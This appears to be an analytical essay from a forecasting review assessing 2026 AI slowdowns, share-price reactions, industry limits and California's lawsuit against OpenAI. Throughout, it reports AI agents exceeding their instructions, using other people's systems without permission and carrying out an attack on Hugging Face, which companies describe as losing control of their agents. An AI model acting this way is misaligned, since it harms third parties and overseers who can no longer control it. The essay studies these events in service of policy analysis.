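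Ordinary market incentives can explain the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns, and the company said it needed to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorized behavior. An agent that exceeds its instructions harms the customer who bought it, so the company selling it has a strong commercial reason to avoid that. OpenAI also kept releasing models after the decision, since by mid-November Google was comparing its own newest model with GPT-6.2 Sol.

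Anthropic's November 30 decision to delay pretraining its next model from November to January is the best evidence against the market-failure view. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, when it learns from a huge body of data. Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters that make its most sensitive models harder to steal.

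A six-week delay is long for an AI company, though short for a government. Amodei said leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up almost half of it. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Each week of delay therefore gives up about as much progress on such tasks as two weeks would have the year before.

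The real loss is probably smaller than that. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) cites a note to Amodei's essay saying that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic can also use its computing power to serve customers in the meantime.

The 14-day wait is a lighter burden. It begins after Anthropic finishes training a model that surpasses the best existing ones. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research that would make future models more capable, but they may use it for security, alignment and safety work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. If a company finished such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover 15 percent of the time between models, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would cover between two-thirds and nearly all of it. Research would continue during either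 wait using the previous model.

OpenAI's August pause also appears to settle Manifold's question about whether a major technology company would pause or limit AI work for safety. If Manifold resolves it as Yes, the thinly traded May 2026 forecast will score poorly.

### Whether slowing down was punished

The market-failure view implies that these decisions should have hurt the companies. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." But a company that has just lost control of its agents has a reason to emphasize its sacrifices, and the statement includes no figure an outsider could check.

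Anthropic had been listed for eleven days when it announced its delay, so its share price offers a more independent measure. The shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press report. Investors may have been rewarding the company for slowing down, but the price had been moving sharply since the listing.

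| Date | Anthropic's share price |
|---|---|
| November 19, offer price | $83.00 |
| November 19, close | $97.17 |
| Low point of the following week | $73.85 |
| November 27, close | $91.88 |
| November 30, close on the day of the announcement | $106.45 |
| December 3, highest price during trading | $123.20 |

The recovery started before the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 11 percent on the Friday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), and were up more than 3 percent in early trading on Monday. MSCI, whose share indexes many funds track, was about to add Anthropic to its main global indexes on December 1. These funds usually buy a new member on the last trading day before the change, which was that Monday, the day of Amodei's essay.

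Other news was also helping the shares. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq-100 index in December, which would force more funds to buy its shares. An analyst had also published a high estimate of its revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes rumors over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption. The company did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but a trader who believed them might have concluded that its models were further ahead than anybody knew. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* has the only list of causes that mentions the delay. It counts the delay as bad news for the shares, but a computer program wrote the article.

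The share price therefore suggests only that investors did not penalize the delay heavily, not that they liked it. If the announcement alone had lowered the price by 5 percent, other factors that day would have had to raise it by 22 percent. Anthropic's shares had gained 11 percent the previous session without such an announcement, so the day's total gain could easily hide a small penalty but probably not a very large one.

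A single day is also too short for this test. In the race model, a careful company suffers when a rival overtakes it, and customers cannot leave for a better AI model until somebody releases one. Investors may have believed Amodei's claim that Anthropic would not lose its place in six weeks.

Google is the obvious candidate to overtake it. On November 18 the company released Gemini 4 Neon. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) places the model third on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score from many ability tests. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ*, a Turkish report on the launch, gives Neon 61 points, against 59 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6.2 Sol, with only larger and slower models ahead. Google says Neon also costs 50 to 80 percent less per task than other leading models. Claude still did better on two programming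 tests.

These figures don't show that Google profited from its rivals' caution. Neon came out 12 days before Anthropic announced its delay, so the delay cannot have helped it. OpenAI's pauses could have helped, but OpenAI had resumed training seven weeks earlier. Companies were already overtaking each other every few months before anybody paused, and a two-point lead on an index is small. Customers moving to Google would be better evidence, but nobody has yet shown that they did.

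Critics of Anthropic can also argue that the delay was good for its business. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices to demand a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Nolan adds that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with it. Losing such people hurts a company that markets itself as careful, which gives it a business reason to listen to them. Opponents of regulation rely on this kind of reputational pressure, and it seems to have had some effect in 2026.

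### Agreements among rivals

Amodei does not think reputation is enough. In September he asked the whole industry to slow down, and in November he argued that voluntary commitments cannot protect the public, because a single company that ignores them can put everybody at risk. He therefore wants a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and let regulators block a model that is too dangerous. The law would also stop companies from training or releasing models past certain levels of ability until their safety measures had improved to match. Askell and colleagues made nearly the same argument in 2019, but Amodei heads a company that had just slowed down on its own.

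Companies could slow down for longer if they acted together. In the race model, when the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can take precautions in proportion to its lead. Amodei says that American companies lead Chinese ones by six to 12 months. A six-week delay is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese companies. On this reasoning, American companies could slow down together for at most a year before losing their lead, unless Chinese companies slowed down too. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

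Hours after Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested how to measure such limits. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that he published the "log-perplexity" of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, in this case a fixed sample of the company's own code, and lower scores mean better predictions.

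| Model or milestone | Log-perplexity | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| Later models | Below 0.80 | Sharp gains in cyberattack skills and mathematics |
| Recent milestone | About 0.76 | Regular solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means the typical probability a model gives the correct next piece rose from about 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki wants AI companies to agree on a first limit, based on this measure and others, and on the safety requirements they must meet before exceeding it.

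Companies' scores on this measure may not be comparable, because they train on different data and split text into pieces differently. The measure can also miss abilities that a model gains in later stages of training. Ball warned in 2025 that earlier thresholds based on computing power would fail in the same way.

Pachocki admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. In the race model, this is dangerous because teams that know each other's abilities take more risk. Publishing the scores would therefore make the race safer only if companies also accepted a common limit and could tell when somebody had passed it.

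A planned AI safety standards organization might set such limits. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to create it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

An industry body of this kind could be too weak, as Responsible Care was for the chemical industry before anyone outside checked its members. It could also restrict competition. Three large rivals that agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel, and competition law exists to prevent such agreements. Stigler would have expected them to write standards that newcomers find hard to meet. A government could reduce both dangers by supervising the standards, but the three companies plan to leave out government supervision, and there are no standards yet to evaluate.

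### California's suit and the other investigations

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and sent OpenAI a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. On November 16 he sued the company and the OpenAI Foundation in state court in San Francisco.

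The suit alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting its agents use other people's systems without permission. It also alleges that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Courts weigh the harm against the conduct's value to society, and the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe tests.

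The nuisance claim is close to the economic idea of an externality. California argues in its complaint that governments, businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' experiments. If California wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests and to give up profits it made by taking these risks, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both remedies would shift the cost back to OpenAI.

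The civil penalties would matter much less than the orders about testing and profits. The state asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 incidents, the OpenAI company and its Foundation would together owe $400,000. A court might count more violations, for instance one for each person OpenAI misled, but the orders would still matter more.

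OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that all the leading AI companies had found in their own models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. His first point is partly right, since Anthropic, Meta and Google had similar incidents. But nobody has reported an attack by those companies' agents as large as the one on Hugging Face, and their incidents do not excuse OpenAI's.

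The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If so, a regulator with legal powers ran into the same hidden-information problem that makes safety hard for customers to judge. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

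The Federal Trade Commission is also examining Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an agency official confirmed to Reuters at the end of September. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. At least eight other states are suing OpenAI, but over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, who are users rather than third parties.

### Whether officials acted too late

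California sued 18 weeks after the attack ended, which is fast for a government and can be read as a sign that the system worked. Courts normally act after somebody is harmed, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. Officials who wait for an accident also know more about what went wrong and are less likely to write rules against dangers that never appear.

Bonta also had reasons to leave the company alone. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-linked venture capital in 2026, half of it connected to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A simple theory of organized interests would have predicted a more lenient attorney general. But Bonta is elected, and he filed the suit two weeks after an election in which most voters in an exit poll said AI would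 do more harm than good. Wolf argued that politicians are rewarded for publicizing a problem, and suing an unpopular company publicizes one whether or not the state wins.

The record before the accident supports prediction 8 more strongly. Governor Newsom vetoed outside audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, then released recommendations for both in November 2026. The evidence of danger was weaker in 2024, but the main change by November 2026 was that AI agents had attacked somebody. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, also left gaps. In *pacing our model development*, OpenAI asked California to amend the law so that developers must monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. The two laws named on the cover of Bonta's complaint are general and much older than SB 53. Officials had likewise used charity law to preserve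 the nonprofit's control of OpenAI.

Still, governments had acted before the attack. Britain set up its task force on advanced AI and Biden issued his order in 2023. SB 53 became law ten months before the attack, and Trump issued his order on early access to new models a month before. These measures all cost governments little, and only Biden's order and SB 53 placed duties on companies.

Whether waiting was a mistake depends on how bad the first accident might have been. A court can make OpenAI pay for damage the size of the Hugging Face attack, so little is lost if officials act afterward. But the company could not fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it is worth, and no ruling would help the people the disaster killed. The suit shows that government can respond to moderate, visible harm, but it is not evidence that officials would prevent a catastrophe, the distant risk the prediction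 is about.

### Verdict on prediction 4 and the rest of prediction 8

The first half of prediction 4 came true, in that four companies put third parties at risk. The second half, that a company slowing down alone will not keep it up, is still undecided. OpenAI's pauses ended after days or weeks, but it said from the start that they would last only until it had better safeguards. Anthropic's delay began at the end of November, and the company has committed to it only until January.

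The slowdowns still count as evidence against the market-failure view, because someone who held it would have thought them less likely than someone with no theory would, even after hearing about the break-ins. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Event | Believer in the market-failure view | No theory | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system under test harms outsiders by the end of 2026 | 85% | 60% | 1.4 |
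| After that, a leading company pauses or delays training with no law requiring it | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |

The ratios multiply to about 0.94, so a reader who began at even odds would end at 49 percent. The average Brier scores are 0.19 for the believer and 0.16 for the forecaster with no theory. The view's predictions of harm were good, but they underestimated what public embarrassment could make companies do. If Anthropic extends its delay while Google and OpenAI move ahead, the second event will deserve much more weight. If Anthropic starts training in January without meeting its safety goals, the second half of the prediction will look right after all.

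The rest of prediction 8 is undecided, because a careful reader could count the record either way. Governments acted before the accident where that was easy, but no state went to court to change how a company tests its models until a company had visibly lost control of its models. If a believer in the government-failure view had given that order of events a 90 percent chance and a forecaster with no theory had given it 75 percent, their Brier scores would be 0.01 and 0.06. The likelihood ratio of 1.2 would raise a reader's confidence in the government-failure view from 50 to 55 percent. An increase of about that size is appropriate, since governments also regulated medicines and air travel largely in response to accidents.
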